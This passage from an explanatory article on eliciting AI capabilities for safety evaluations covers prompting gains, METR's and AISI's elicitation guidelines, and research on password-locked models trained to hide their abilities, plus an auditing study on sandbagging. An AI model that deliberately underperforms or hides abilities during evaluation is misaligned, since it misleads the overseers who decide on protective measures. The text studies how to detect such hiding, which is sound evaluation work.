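The unit makes the techniques sound more general than they are. Chain of thought helps mostly with multi-step problems, so a gain of 9 on GSM8K doesn't make a model as good at everything as one trained with nine times the computation. The estimates also come from other researchers' published results, and many are lower limits. Davidson and colleagues have low confidence in individual figures and found smaller gains from chain of thought with more recent models. For models that reason without prompting, the gain from a reasoning prompt should be near 1, since none of the five prompts ReasonLab tested significantly improved accuracy.

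Anyone with access to a model can try a new prompt, whereas few organisations could afford the estimated $50 million of computation used to train GPT-4. Even a method that makes each answer 200 times as expensive may cost little if someone needs only one answer. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model's measured capability reaches the dangerous level.

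### Deciding which failures count

A buffer is easier to set if the evaluators have already fixed the failures that others could easily fix. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for doing this. They concern agents that carry out long tasks with tools, and they divide the tasks into a development set for improving the agent and a test set for the reported score. They also sort failures into three kinds:

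| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluators do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses the task | Fix it and run the task again, or count the task as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such errors on the development set |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it in either way, but if it counts as a failure, first try to fix it on the development set |

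METR counts waiting for a user's reply as a spurious failure, and GPT-4 seemed to do this in many of the Codenames games with fixed personas. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators would not use those games to measure how well GPT-4 plays Codenames. They would fix the prompt and rerun the games.

Choosing a method by its score inflates that score, and the separate test set guards against this. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning that the evaluators have fitted the agent to the development tasks. Under the guidelines, evaluators should also use the best-performing version of the model and agent, and provide a signed statement that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically.

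METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The weaknesses listed in METR's *autonomy evals guide* include the labour of reading through failures and the risk of error. The score will be too high if evaluators wrongly classify a real failure as spurious, and too low if they overlook an easily fixable weakness.

The UK government has a similar procedure. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's researchers, who test models on cyberattacks, autonomy and criminal misuse. The checklist requires a suitable baseline, a pilot study and safeguards to keep test questions out of prompt development. Researchers record the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

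The techniques AISI lists include prompting a model to split a task into parts, choosing the best of several replies, and having copies of a model criticise one another. These closely resemble the 2023 methods. AISI uses them to find the most a model can do, so a technique that helps on a single dangerous task is worth trying even if it doesn't beat the others on average.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. A novice might type a plain request, while a skilled group could write expert prompts and pay for many copies of a model. In the capability formula, each attacker has a different budget and set of available methods, so the same model has a different C for each.

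### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

To find out whether elicitation works, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a stronger model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The trained model solved problems at its full ability when given the password, and otherwise gave answers about as bad as the weaker model's. The researchers then tested whether elicitation could recover the full performance without the password.

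They did this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition mathematics, training on a single high-quality solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one group of mathematics problems also restored performance on the others.

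Fine-tuning worked less well when a weaker model wrote the example solutions, and recovered only part of the ability however many examples were used. Reinforcement learning, which needs no example solutions, recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward.

The most capable models may be able to do things that no human expert can demonstrate, in which case evaluators have no good examples to train them on.

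The experiment doesn't compare fine-tuning with prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting because they didn't try to train the models to resist clever prompts. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration reliably recovered deliberately hidden abilities, while prompting did not.

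Fine-tuning seems to be the stronger method, but it changes what evaluators are measuring. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so any ability it brings out was already there. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that changing a model's internal operation may add capabilities the original lacked. If accuracy jumps after fine-tuning on one example, the model almost certainly had the ability already, because one solved problem can't teach competition mathematics. After many thousands of examples, it may have learned something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a formal framework for distinguishing the two cases and calls the distinction essential for evaluating capabilities and safety.

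The appropriate measure depends on who will have access to the model. If people can only send it text, the most they can get from it is what the best prompt elicits. If they can download its parameters, or a thief could steal them, the risk also includes abilities that a small amount of fine-tuning would add.

### One plain prompt or the strongest method

Some evaluators use the same simple prompt for every model. HELM's designers, quoted by Aali and colleagues, wanted to encourage models that respond well to ordinary language, without "model-specific incantations". A fixed prompt also takes few resources, is easy to reproduce and is hard to manipulate. It shows how models compare on the same plain request, which is the kind many users make.

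No prompt is equally plain to every model, which weakens this approach. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats, and Aali and colleagues recommend showing leaderboard results under several prompts. If one model leads under all of these prompts, that is much better evidence of greater capability than a lead under one.

Safety evaluators look for the highest possible score because they want to know what a determined user could do with the model. A plain prompt is misleading for this purpose, even if every model gets the same one. The highest score found is still not an upper limit on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better method. Evaluators who need an upper estimate have to add a margin, such as Davidson and colleagues' buffer.

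Strong elicitation makes models harder to compare, because the results depend on how much effort went into prompting each model. A developer who tries 100 prompts on its own model and only one on a rival's could gain up to 7.7 points on a 151-question test by luck alone. Aali and colleagues warn that leaderboards could encourage this, and suggest that leaderboards disclose how much searching went into each prompt.
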